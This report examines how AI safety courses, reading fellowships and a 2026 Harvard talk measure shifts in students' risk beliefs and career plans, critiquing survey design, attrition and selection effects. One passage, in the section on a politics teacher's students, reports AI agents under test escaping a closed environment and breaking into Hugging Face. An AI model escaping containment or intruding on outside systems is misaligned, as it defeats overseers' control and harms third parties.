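# Measured effects of AI safety courses and introductory fellowships on students' risk beliefs and career plans

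## The courses and the figures they publish

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, up to human extinction, and how people might prevent it. Courses on it are recent. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact says in *About us* that it began with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and has since trained over 10,000 people. Student groups elsewhere run their own reading programmes, some computer science departments now offer the subject for credit, and a few organisations pay people to spend a summer on it.

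Many of these programmes publish figures on how worried their students were about AI before and after the course, how many now plan to work on AI safety, and how many found jobs in it. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the type of programme, since a graduate seminar at Harvard and a five-day course on Zoom enrol different kinds of students and have different aims.

### Four kinds of programme

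Harvard ran its first for-credit course on AI safety in autumn 2025, under the computer scientist Boaz Barak. On the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R*, Barak announced 13 graduate-level lectures and asked for knowledge of proofs and probability and the ability to train a basic neural network. He capped the class, and applicants first had to submit a "homework zero" that replicated research on emergent misalignment, according to his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). Emergent misalignment is the finding that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to misbehave in unrelated ways.

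The course aimed mostly to teach research, and students finished with a paper and a poster. But Barak also wrote that he would consider it "a great success of the course" if its graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at competitors of OpenAI. He has a second job at OpenAI, which he disclosed to students as a potential conflict of interest. Some students probably enrolled for the credit. When Harvard (2025) asked in its official evaluation why they had enrolled, 22 ticked "elective" and 14 ticked a concentration or department requirement, which a voluntary reading group could not fulfil. The University of Massachusetts Amherst has a course of this kind in autumn 2026, on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The Five Colleges catalogue lists it as *Computer Science 690S*.

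An introductory fellowship is a part-time reading and discussion programme, usually about eight weeks long and often run by students. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST, earlier the Harvard AI Safety Team) runs one every semester and summer. Groups meet for two hours a week over a free lunch or dinner, and AISST members with research experience lead the discussion. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, most fellows have been Harvard students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and they need to know some machine learning before they start. AISST reports receiving over a hundred applications each semester and accepting around half. The admission figure is old, because it comes from an FAQ that lists autumn 2023 as the latest round, on a page that now invites applications for spring 2026. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported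 that the fellowship had roughly 50 students in 2023, which is consistent with AISST's figures.

In their call for summer 2025, *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, the organisers described reducing catastrophic risks from AI as "one of the most important problems of our time", so the reading group argues for this view as well as teaching the subject. AISST also recruits through the reading group, since it generally expects people to complete an introductory fellowship before they apply for membership.

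A cohort course puts people who mostly don't know each other into small online groups. In BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, about eight participants and a facilitator meet on Zoom for two hours, and participants spend another three hours reading and writing. They do this five times, over five days or five weeks, for a total of 25 hours. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The course is free, and BlueDot designed it for professionals who want to redirect their skills, people already heading into the field, and serious newcomers.

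BlueDot Impact selects its students. According to its *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you*, staff have rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications and accepted people with more modest titles who were already hard at work. The courses are plainly meant to influence careers. In *Who we are*, from around the start of 2024, BlueDot described its method as finding promising people, giving them arguments and frameworks, and then connecting them to employers, and said that a course's impact depends on what alumni go on to do.

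The paid summer programme is closer to a research job. ERA (originally the Existential Risk Alliance), in Cambridge, England, gives each fellow a mentor and a desk for ten weeks and a stipend of £10,000, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge notice, dated the 2026 summer round 6 July to 11 September. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, including undergraduates and a man who has advised the office of Spain's prime minister. Anyone aged 18 or over may apply, but ERA is much more selective than a reading group. Applicants spend about two hours on short essays, and ERA interviews roughly the top fifth. It then interviews the applicants it likes best again and contacts their referees.

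ERA looks for people "committed to our mission", so it must have little room to change their beliefs. It hopes to change their skills, contacts and next job. *Announcing ERA* records that ERA took over the programme from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in 2023, so older figures appear under another name. A similar scheme in Massachusetts, run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, offered nine weeks, $10,000 and free housing (*Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*).

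Some people attend more than one of these programmes. At least six of ERA's 24 summer fellows say in their biographies that they have joined another AI safety training programme. One is a BlueDot alumnus, and another has completed two technical fellowships and now facilitates BlueDot courses. If one of these fellows takes a job in the field, each programme they attended can truthfully list the hire, so anyone who adds up the programmes' totals will count it more than once.

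BlueDot uses its headline figure of 10,000 for people trained, for people who have taken its courses and for alumni, although someone who leaves after one session has arguably taken a course without graduating from it. In a self-description that was still online in July 2026, BlueDot Impact gave the number as over 5,000. The total may have doubled in a few months, but it seems more likely that the page was out of date or that the 10,000 figure is based on a wider definition. In its yearly history, BlueDot lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, which comes to 1,300, yet around the end of 2023 it reported over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses. It may have run other courses in 2022 that the history leaves out.

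### From applicant to job

A person hears of a course, applies, gets in, finishes, answers a survey and perhaps takes a job, and every figure about these programmes is measured at one of these stages. Some people drop out at each stage, and they tend to differ from those who stay. A count of people who reached a late stage therefore means little unless the reader knows which earlier group it is a share of.

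Harvard's course is a useful example because its staff published several of the counts. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. The official evaluation lists a class of 65, of whom 44 responded and 35 rated the course overall. The staff also ran their own survey, which 21 of 69 students answered (the two counts of the class differ slightly). Their summary of how the course influenced students' plans comes mainly from those 21. It may be accurate for them, but whether it also describes the other 48 is unknown. It provides almost no information about the 200 or so people who expressed interest but never joined the class.

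Organisers measure three outcomes. A risk belief is the probability a person gives to a catastrophe caused by AI, or their stated level of concern about one. A stated plan is what the person intends to do, such as apply for research posts or change thesis topic. Actual work is a job, a funded project or a doctoral place in the field, which someone other than the participant can in principle check.

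A change in one of these is weak evidence about the others. A medical student can come to think an AI catastrophe more likely and stay in medicine, because she has no aptitude for the work or doubts that it would help. Enthusiasm can also rise while fear falls. One student wrote in the Harvard evaluation of having learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI", and in the same comment of being excited to belong to a generation that can shape it. Another recommended the course highly and added that it had not inspired a complete change of research interests. (Ratings of the course itself are something else again. Of the 35 who gave one, 23 chose "excellent", and that tells a reader nothing about how many of the 23 changed their minds about anything.)

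Students who plan to work in AI safety may be held back by a lack of vacancies, visa restrictions or the need to pay rent. BlueDot Impact states on its home page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, which is fewer than its own alumni, so its alumni can't all be working in the field yet. Conversely, someone who accepted a post before the first session can later be counted as a graduate working in AI safety without any change in their beliefs or plans.

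### The basic terms

Much of the evidence on beliefs and plans comes from before-and-after surveys, in which organisers ask participants the same questions at the start and end of a course. The average answer can change because some students drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that at the start five students put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and five put it at 30%, so the average is 20%. If four of the students who said 10% get bored and leave, and the remaining six give the same answers at the end, the average is now about 27%, and the organisers could report a rise of seven percentage points.

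The loss of those four students is called attrition. The usual correction is to use a matched sample, which includes only participants whose first and last answers the organisers can link. The six students who stayed averaged 27% both before and after the course, so the matched sample shows no rise. But it still excludes the four who left, and they may be the people the course failed to persuade.

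A selection effect is a difference in results caused by who applied, was admitted, finished or answered, rather than by the teaching. Attrition and admission both produce selection effects, and the effect of admission is probably large for these programmes. BlueDot wants people who are already taking action, and Barak's applicants replicated a research result over the summer just to be considered for a place. People like that would likely do more about AI than their classmates even without the course.

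Participants sometimes guess what they would have believed or done without the course, but nobody can observe this counterfactual. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes a testimonial from a 2023 fellow who thinks it "highly likely" that they would not hold their current position without the fellowship. That is some evidence of the fellowship's effect, but the fellow has no experience of the alternative to compare it with.

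A more reliable approach is to estimate what would have happened without the course by using a comparison group of similar people who did not take it. If worry rose by the same amount in both groups during a spring of alarming AI news, the course probably added nothing to it. Similar people are hard to find. Rejected applicants are an obvious choice because they also wanted to take the course, but the organisers rejected them for reasons that may set them apart from the students, though those judgements can be wrong. In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, staff looked up a few people they had turned down and concluded, from what those people were now doing, that they probably should have accepted them. BlueDot took this as a flaw in its admissions, but it also weakly suggests that some promising applicants do well without the course.

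### Who uses the figures

Organisers use the figures to decide what to change and whom to admit next time, and staff at other universities may use them to decide whether to copy a course. The Harvard teaching assistant wrote the post for those staff. Below it, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited faculty and graduate students to run their own versions and said help with administrative costs might be available.

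Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* lists a grant of £661,720, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* lists one of $350,000. A funder who wants to know whether such grants changed anyone's career will often have to start from the programme's own reports.

The programs advertise these figures to applicants. BlueDot claims on its home page, shortly above the application deadlines, that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. MATS, a research fellowship for people further along, lists 527 alumni in its call for applicants, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and states that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 are working in AI safety or security.

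In most of these cases, the organisation that publishes the figure also taught the course and chose the question, and it stands to gain applicants or money from a favourable result. This affects which figures reach the public, though it doesn't make them false. ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows. Its alumni page has twelve testimonials and a list of 27 former fellows with their employers. ERA picked these 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list doesn't show what share of its fellows went into the field.

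Generation, a job-training charity with no connection to AI safety, has written openly about the same problem. In *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit*, it says that it uses its job placement rate in funder reports, public commitments and board materials, and that its old formula left out graduates it had lost touch with. The rate fell when the charity changed the formula.

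## Asking students how likely they think an AI catastrophe is

How worried students appear to be about AI catastrophe can depend on the question they are asked. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked Harvard students whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% agreed. The researchers also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in a free-text box. Of the 134 answers they sorted by hand, 44 were about lost jobs and nine were about extinction.

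Someone could accurately cite the 40% to show that Harvard students worry about extinction, or the nine to show that they don't.

### Numbers, scales and open questions

The most direct method is to ask for a probability and let people write any number. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares (2026), who later used one of its extinction questions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Answers ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The American public's answers are similarly skewed. Rethink Priorities,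 a research group, reports a median of about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

One extreme answer shifts the mean more in a course than in a larger survey, because the groups are small. If 19 students in a class of 20 keep their answers and one goes from 5% to 90%, the class mean rises by more than four percentage points. The median would usually change little, and a count of who went up and who went down would show that only one student changed her answer.

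Many surveys instead ask how much respondents agree with a statement or how concerned they are. Such questions are easier to answer, but they don't measure probability. A student who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may think that is ample reason for a global effort, while one who puts it at 30% may think nothing can be done. "Concerned" is even vaguer. In an earlier poll, from April 2023, Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use the word for how probable an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. When Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry and likelihood separately, 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, while 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years.

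Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. Later in the same poll, 46% said this about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. The nuclear figure is 23 points higher than the figure for the human race ending from any cause, even though anyone concerned about the former should also be concerned about the latter.

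Few people name AI catastrophe when asked an open question that doesn't list any risks. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked people for the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, and Rethink Priorities reports that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the survey results suggest they are not. But a researcher who puts extinction at 10% can still worry most about misinformation. Such questions measure what comes to mind first, and eight weeks of reading about AI catastrophes will probably change that whether or not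 the student finds the arguments convincing.

### The event, the date and the conditions

A student could honestly put the chance of "an AI catastrophe" at 60% or 2%, depending on what she takes the term to mean. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

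Students may also disagree about what counts as AI causing something. In *how my students think about ai*, a teacher who writes as dvd describes students who saw stories of "rogue" AI as cases of defective products, and talk of rogue behaviour as a way for companies to escape blame. Some of these students might expect many deaths but attribute them all to the companies.

Estimates are hard to compare when they cover different periods or give no date. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50 years. Published personal estimates often leave out the date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an October 2026 essay, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or coordinates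 a slowdown. Because only Williams's estimate has a date, the 20-point gap doesn't measure how much more pessimistic he is than Irving.

Williams's "if" is a condition, and conditions can move an answer a long way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about the same catastrophe, a tenth of humanity dead, under slow and rapid AI progress:

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
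|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a course persuaded a student only that AI will progress faster than she thought, her unconditional estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would go up, even though her view of how dangerous any given system is had not changed.

Some changes of wording matter less than these. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the researcher survey, the organisers assigned respondents at random to one of three extinction questions, and the medians in 2023 were 5% or 10% depending on the version. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of significant framing effects in expert surveys generally. YouGov, though, removed an earlier question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" and got the same 46% concerned about AI as before. (YouGov changed several other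 things at once, so some of the changes may have cancelled out.)

### Retrospective questions and the expected answer

If a survey uses the same odd wording before and after a course, the distortion cancels out of the difference only if participants understand the words in the same way both times. But a course teaches people new meanings. At the start, a student may read "AI catastrophe" as war with autonomous weapons and answer 20%. By the end, she may read it as humans losing control of AI and answer 20% again. The survey would then record no change, even though her view has changed a lot.

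A retrospective question can account for changes in how students understand the danger. At the end of the course, organisers ask them how likely they would have said a catastrophe was at the start, given what they now understand the term to mean. This takes only one survey, so there are no answers to link. But students have to remember a belief they may never have held very clearly, and after giving eight weeks of evenings to a course, they have some reason to feel that it changed them. Nobody can check their answers against a record, and the survey misses people who dropped out early. A retrospective question is therefore useful alongside a before-and-after survey, but is a weak replacement for one.

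Participants can also tell which answer the organisers would like. Rethink Priorities notes that people may understate their worry for fear of seeming unhinged, or overstate it for fear of seeming naive. Overstatement seems more likely in an introductory fellowship, since the people leading the discussion usually think the danger is serious. Some participants also want something from the organisers, such as membership of AISST or an introduction to an employer through BlueDot.

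Rethink Priorities tried to check indirectly whether people understate their own worry about AI. It asked them to estimate what share of the population would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people report an embarrassing opinion more freely when they attribute it to others. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer themselves. People may have been hiding their own worry, or they may just be bad at guessing what others think. Rethink Priorities said it couldn't tell from its data which explanation was right.

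Anonymity reduces the pressure and so makes answers more candid, but the two surveys are harder to link without names or email addresses. A common compromise is a code that participants can rebuild from memory, such as the day of the month on which they were born plus the last three digits of their phone number. People sometimes mistype these codes, which shrinks the matched sample. Wrong matches are worse, because a difference between two people is then recorded as a change in one person's view. Leaving off names may not help much in a discussion group of eight if the form also asks for year and subject, since there may be only one law student in the group.

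### One evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares published their questions, scales and counts in unusual detail, so their study shows how these choices work in practice. It covers one public event, not a course. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

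Attendees could answer an anonymous poll on their phones before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked what probability they gave to future AI advances ending in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They took the question from the researcher survey and added the condition that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The question didn't specify a date by which this would happen. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people across the two polls but don't explain how they linked anonymous answers.

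Attendees chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated the mean using the midpoint of each range. The mean for the 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Recording estimates as ranges hides some changes and magnifies others. A student who went from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged, while one who went from 59% to 61% would count as having risen 20 points. The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale, where "under 5%" would cover every figure in the experts' slow-progress row above. A student whose estimate rose fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, would show no change. The middle option of the seven is 40–60%, and people with no number in mind may well pick it, which could account for part of the high starting level.

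In their conclusion, Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. This looks like a much bigger effect than 6.4 points because, with an odd number of people, the median can only be one of the seven midpoints, so it either stays the same or jumps. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same range both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

The study also has a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which looks like near-proof that the talk worked. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data, in this case the 35 people who changed range. Under one hypothesis, anybody who changed was equally likely to go up or down. Under the other, the chance of going up was 29/35, or about 83%. Dividing the probability of the data under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first gives:

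(29/35 ÷ 1/2)^29 × (6/35 ÷ 1/2)^6 ≈ 3,734

The ratio compares the number of people who raised their estimates with the number who lowered them. It leaves out the 54 whose estimates didn't change, and it doesn't measure what the same people would have answered without the talk. If all 29 who raised their estimates had done so just to please the speaker, the ratio would be the same.

Kestin and Soares also took the 83% from the results themselves, and no other value could fit those results better. With this method, even an unremarkable split of 20 up and 15 down gives a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 against an even chance. A stricter method is to spread the second hypothesis evenly over every possible chance from 0 to 100% before looking at the data, which reduces the ratio from 3,734 to about 588, still a very large number. Luck almost certainly doesn't explain why more people went up than down,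 but this calculation can't be used to determine whether they were persuaded or just being polite.

### Newcomers and experts

The second poll also asked people how much they had heard about these arguments before that day. Converted from percentages to people, the results by familiarity were:

| Heard or read before | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
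| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and must have gone up, since the table accounts for only 28 of the 29.)

The pattern fits the idea that arguments persuade people most on first hearing. It is also the most interesting result for courses, because their students are often newcomers. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only at the end. People startled by the talk might have felt they had known very little, while those who were unmoved might have said they had heard it all before. That could explain some of the pattern, and asking before the talk would have ruled it out. The experts rated their own expertise, and only two of them changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments,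 though they call the finding tentative.

The study has other limits. Soares gave the talk and is an author of the study, and his co-author moderated. The audience chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and half of them are missing from the matched sample. People answered the second poll on the same day, so the study did not measure how many still held the new view a month later. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, while 13 were retired.

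### What counts as a normal starting point

Before the talk, the audience already gave much higher answers than every group Kestin and Soares compare it with. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. In the audience, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to several causes, including self-selection, the added condition, the ranges and two years of AI progress.

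Agreement with the statement also started so high that it had little room to rise (a ceiling effect). It went from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%, a change barely visible in the overall figure.

The undergraduate survey is the closest of these baselines for a university course. Hirabayashi and colleagues sent it to all Harvard undergraduates in April 2024 and kept 273 of 326 responses after a reading check. Computer science students were overrepresented, and two of the four authors belonged to AISST, which may have influenced who answered. The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement than the 175 who hadn't. The class may not explain this difference, because students who choose an AI class may have thought more about AI beforehand, and the survey was given only once.

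Newer surveys of young people mostly measure other worries. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* asked whether the spread of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and found that young adults' concern was still rising. Scripps News' *College students fear AI 'job apocalypse'* covers a poll of 2,000 US students in which 69% feared that AI would make it harder to find a job. Neither result gives a baseline for how likely students think a catastrophe is, but Pew's suggests that their concern may rise during a semester even without a course.

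### A short set of questions

An organiser could cover most of this with six questions. Students would write a code instead of their name on the form and return it to someone other than the discussion leader. The first four questions belong in both surveys, with identical wording.

1. What one thing most worries you about AI? (This comes first, before the later questions can suggest an answer.)
2. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species before 2100? Decimals such as 0.1% are fine.
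3. What would your answer be if governments and other outsiders did little to restrain AI companies?
4. How strongly do you agree or disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement? (The form should give its exact words, so that the answers can stand beside the published polls.)
5. At the start only: how much have you already heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity?
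6. At the end only: thinking of question 2 as you understand it now, what would you have answered before the course, and what has changed your mind most, if anything has: the readings, the discussions, the news or something else?

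## What happened to risk beliefs in actual classes

In spring 2011, ten years before BlueDot's first reading groups, Geoff Anders tried to convince two undergraduate classes that AGI would soon kill everyone. He spent three sessions on the subject with each class and surveyed the students before and after. In *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011), he called this the first study of its kind, as far as he knew. He wrote that he aimed to shift his students' attitudes as far as possible and used both rational and non-rational methods.

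In Anders's exercise on planning, students considered an AGI whose only goal was to become the best possible chess player and suggested what it would do. When they said that it would study the rules and calculate moves, he pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power and stop it from reaching its goal. A backup generator would solve this, but the humans might not want to install one. He kept asking how the AI would manage each step, and the students had to come up with the answers. He also showed two clips from *Terminator 2* and a video of BigDog, a four-legged robot that many people find creepy. He tried to hide his own opinion throughout.

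After the three sessions, students expected AGI to have a larger and worse effect on the world than they had expected before. The shift was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one like it, but it could still be small.

The classes were small enough for a few students to distort the averages. In *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, an online discussion of the study, a reader noticed that three students in the 8:30 a.m. class had no first answer in the data table, which listed their whole final answer as their change, as if they had started from zero. For example, if 15 students each rose by one point and three students with no first answer finished at seven, the table would show an average rise of two points instead of one. Anders corrected the mistake, accidentally brought it back in a later version and corrected it again.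 His conclusions didn't change, because he had drawn them from a matched sample that left these students out.

### Would any threat have worked?

One commenter in the same discussion was unimpressed by the result. If undergraduates have already heard of a threat, the commenter argued, "a competent believing professor requiring attendance" can make them take it more seriously. The commenter wanted two control groups. One would learn nothing in particular about AI, and the other would learn about a different threat, such as an alien invasion or the biblical End Times. (The commenter had also considered lessons arguing that AGI is safe, but couldn't see how to teach them neutrally. Another commenter agreed, since most of those arguments are replies to arguments for the danger.)

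Anders replied that he probably didn't need a group that learned nothing about AI, because his first survey was enough of a comparison. He found the idea of teaching another threat interesting.

Anders was mostly right about the first group. A class that learns nothing about AI helps detect changes that would have happened anyway, and three sessions leave little time for those. AI was in the news that spring after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February, but the news probably didn't convince two classes that AGI would be a disaster. The same reply would be much weaker for a semester-long course today, when young adults' concern about AI is rising anyway. The first survey also can't show whether answering its questions was enough to set students thinking. Anders could easily have checked this by giving one of his two classes both surveys before its AI sessions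 began.

His reply doesn't work for the second group, and he didn't claim that it did. Suppose he had taught one class about AI and another about aliens, and measured worry on a ten-point scale. If each class's worry about its topic rose by two points, the results would show that Anders was a persuasive teacher, but they would be little evidence that the AI arguments were good. If worry about aliens rose by only half a point instead, the AI arguments would look stronger, although films like *Terminator* may have already made students more receptive to them. A survey before the AI sessions can't distinguish these cases, however careful it is.

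Anders wanted to know whether his method of persuasion worked, and it seems to have worked. He wasn't studying how students respond to balanced teaching. An organiser who wants to claim that students learned something would need a better design than his.

### Students who kept their other worries

The students dvd taught in 2026 hadn't signed up to study AI either. dvd teaches global politics at a public university in the United States, and covered AI at the end of the course, in a slot that might otherwise have gone to Ukraine or tariffs. Students did readings and heard lectures on AI, its geopolitics and its risks, and by the time of the discussions they had almost finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both before and after the discussions, most of them thought that AI would wreck their lives without going rogue.

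Jobs worried them most. At least a plurality agreed that AI would have taken the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated. Many raised their hands to say that they personally expected to starve to death because of AI's economic effects. They were in favour of a pause, but mainly a pause in businesses adopting AI, so that people would have time to change their career plans. (A survey question about "AI catastrophe" could easily have produced high numbers in this class, since mass starvation would surely count as one.)

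The students also argued against the idea of rogue AI. They said that ChatGPT does nothing until somebody types a prompt, so it has no desires, has nothing to scheme for and would stop if told to. They thought that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant by an instruction.

They kept to this view when dvd told the summer class about the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a supposedly closed environment and broke into the site. None of the students had heard of the attack, and they didn't find it very interesting, because OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had done so. dvd guessed that they would have reacted differently if a model had broken out of a physics exam to steal the answers, since hacking would not have been part of the task.

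dvd's evidence for all this is uneven. Every student handed in written work before class, but only those who wanted to speak took part in discussion. dvd also drew on a day-long AI workshop for a student organisation, whose participants had volunteered to spend a day on the subject. The account mostly merges these into a consensus, so it's often unclear how many students held a given view. The clearest case is the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to distract people from job losses and environmental damage. Students put this forward independently in their written work and then again in discussion. The idea that AI leaders must expect to push the technology much further before it becomes dangerous came only from the discussion. As a commenter pointed out, undergraduates who enjoy arguing about politics with a professor tend to hold certain views.

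Students did the written work before the discussion, so even that can't show how the discussion affected them. But their scepticism was probably sincere. They sometimes deferred to dvd, for example by accepting the distinction between narrow and general AI because, as dvd put it, "the guy who grades the exam says so". If they thought dvd took rogue AI seriously, agreeing about that would have been the easy answer too. Another instructor, who had taught AI risk at a state university that year, replied that some students had found the arguments convincing but many remained sceptical.

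The two accounts don't establish that students have become harder to persuade since 2011, though they may have, since today's students use chatbots every day and already have opinions about them. dvd didn't ask students for probabilities before and after the class, so their average estimate could have risen from, say, 1% to 5% without anyone noticing in discussion. We also can't tell from Anders's averages how many of his students ended the third session thinking he was wrong.

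### Courses that asked about something else

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, describe a seven-week AI safety course at a science and engineering university in Japan. It was a graduate course, though exchange students could take it as undergraduates. The class met for three and a half hours a week and covered topics from basic machine learning to alignment and everyday problems such as chatbots making things up. In 2024, 35 students enrolled, and 19 answered an anonymous questionnaire the university sent them at the end of the course.

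The questionnaire had students rate how well they had achieved each of three learning goals (the fundamentals of machine learning, the range of its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety), how actively they had taken part, and how satisfied they were. For ethics and safety, 16 of the 19 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal, and two said they had not achieved it at all.

None of the rating questions was about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much it worried the student, and there was no earlier survey for comparison. Students who finished the course with opposite views on whether AI will kill everyone could have given the same top rating for safety reasoning.

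Tan and colleagues accept that a voluntary survey at the end of the course may over-represent satisfied students and can't show that the course caused the gains. They intend to add tests before and after the course. They still call the design effective, but 16 favourable self-assessments in a class of 35 aren't enough to establish that. The paper's only figures on what students fear come from a 2021 survey of students in Japan, in which 58% of moral concerns were about unemployment and 3% were about malicious AI. dvd's students were also mainly worried about work.

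Harvard's course provides a little more evidence about beliefs, though again only from the end of the course. The head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise the 21 answers to the staff's own questionnaire and edited the result very lightly. According to the summary in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, many students came away with more nuanced views on the risks and on how soon advanced AI might arrive, while some said that their high-level stance had not radically changed. It's difficult to conclude much from this, because "some" could mean three students or ten, and a more nuanced view of a risk could be a higher or a lower estimate of it. Getting into the class also took work, so many students probably had a settled view before the first lecture.

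A few courses on AI in general have surveyed students more than once. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports on a spring 2026 course in which students answered the same eight questions in weeks 1 and 13. Repeating the questions is a good way to measure change, but they covered students' confidence in the skills the course taught, not their beliefs about AI risk. The paper calls its results preliminary because they came from a single class with no comparison group.

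*The World of AI* (2025) describes a course for first-year engineering students and compares their initial survey answers with their final presentation marks. These are different measures, so the gap between them isn't a before-and-after change. In a final survey, students rated how well the course had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs to AI.

A drop in worry would count as a success for that engineering course, while many people who run introductory fellowships would be pleased by a rise. But a student's worry can go up or down without her beliefs becoming more accurate.

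### Learning or persuasion

Students can be persuaded to change their risk estimates without understanding a reason to, so a changed estimate doesn't always show learning. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than the statistical ones because people found them more vivid. One victim's story is usually worse evidence about a risk than a statistic, so readers were probably responding to something other than evidence. Anders's robot video may have worked the same way.

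One way to look for learning is to check whether some students lower their estimates. A student who reasons well can't expect in advance that a course will raise her estimate on average. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that the course will move her to 30%. To be consistent, she must think that the other possibility is a fall to 10%:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

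A student who is sure her estimate will be 30% after a course should already say 30%. So it's somewhat suspicious if nearly everyone's estimate goes up every time a course runs. This can be innocent, though, because newcomers may all be missing the same fact. If a class learns that its town is on a fault line, everyone should think an earthquake more likely. Some students' estimates will fall even in a one-sided course, because people who haven't thought much about a probability may say 20% one month and 15% the next.

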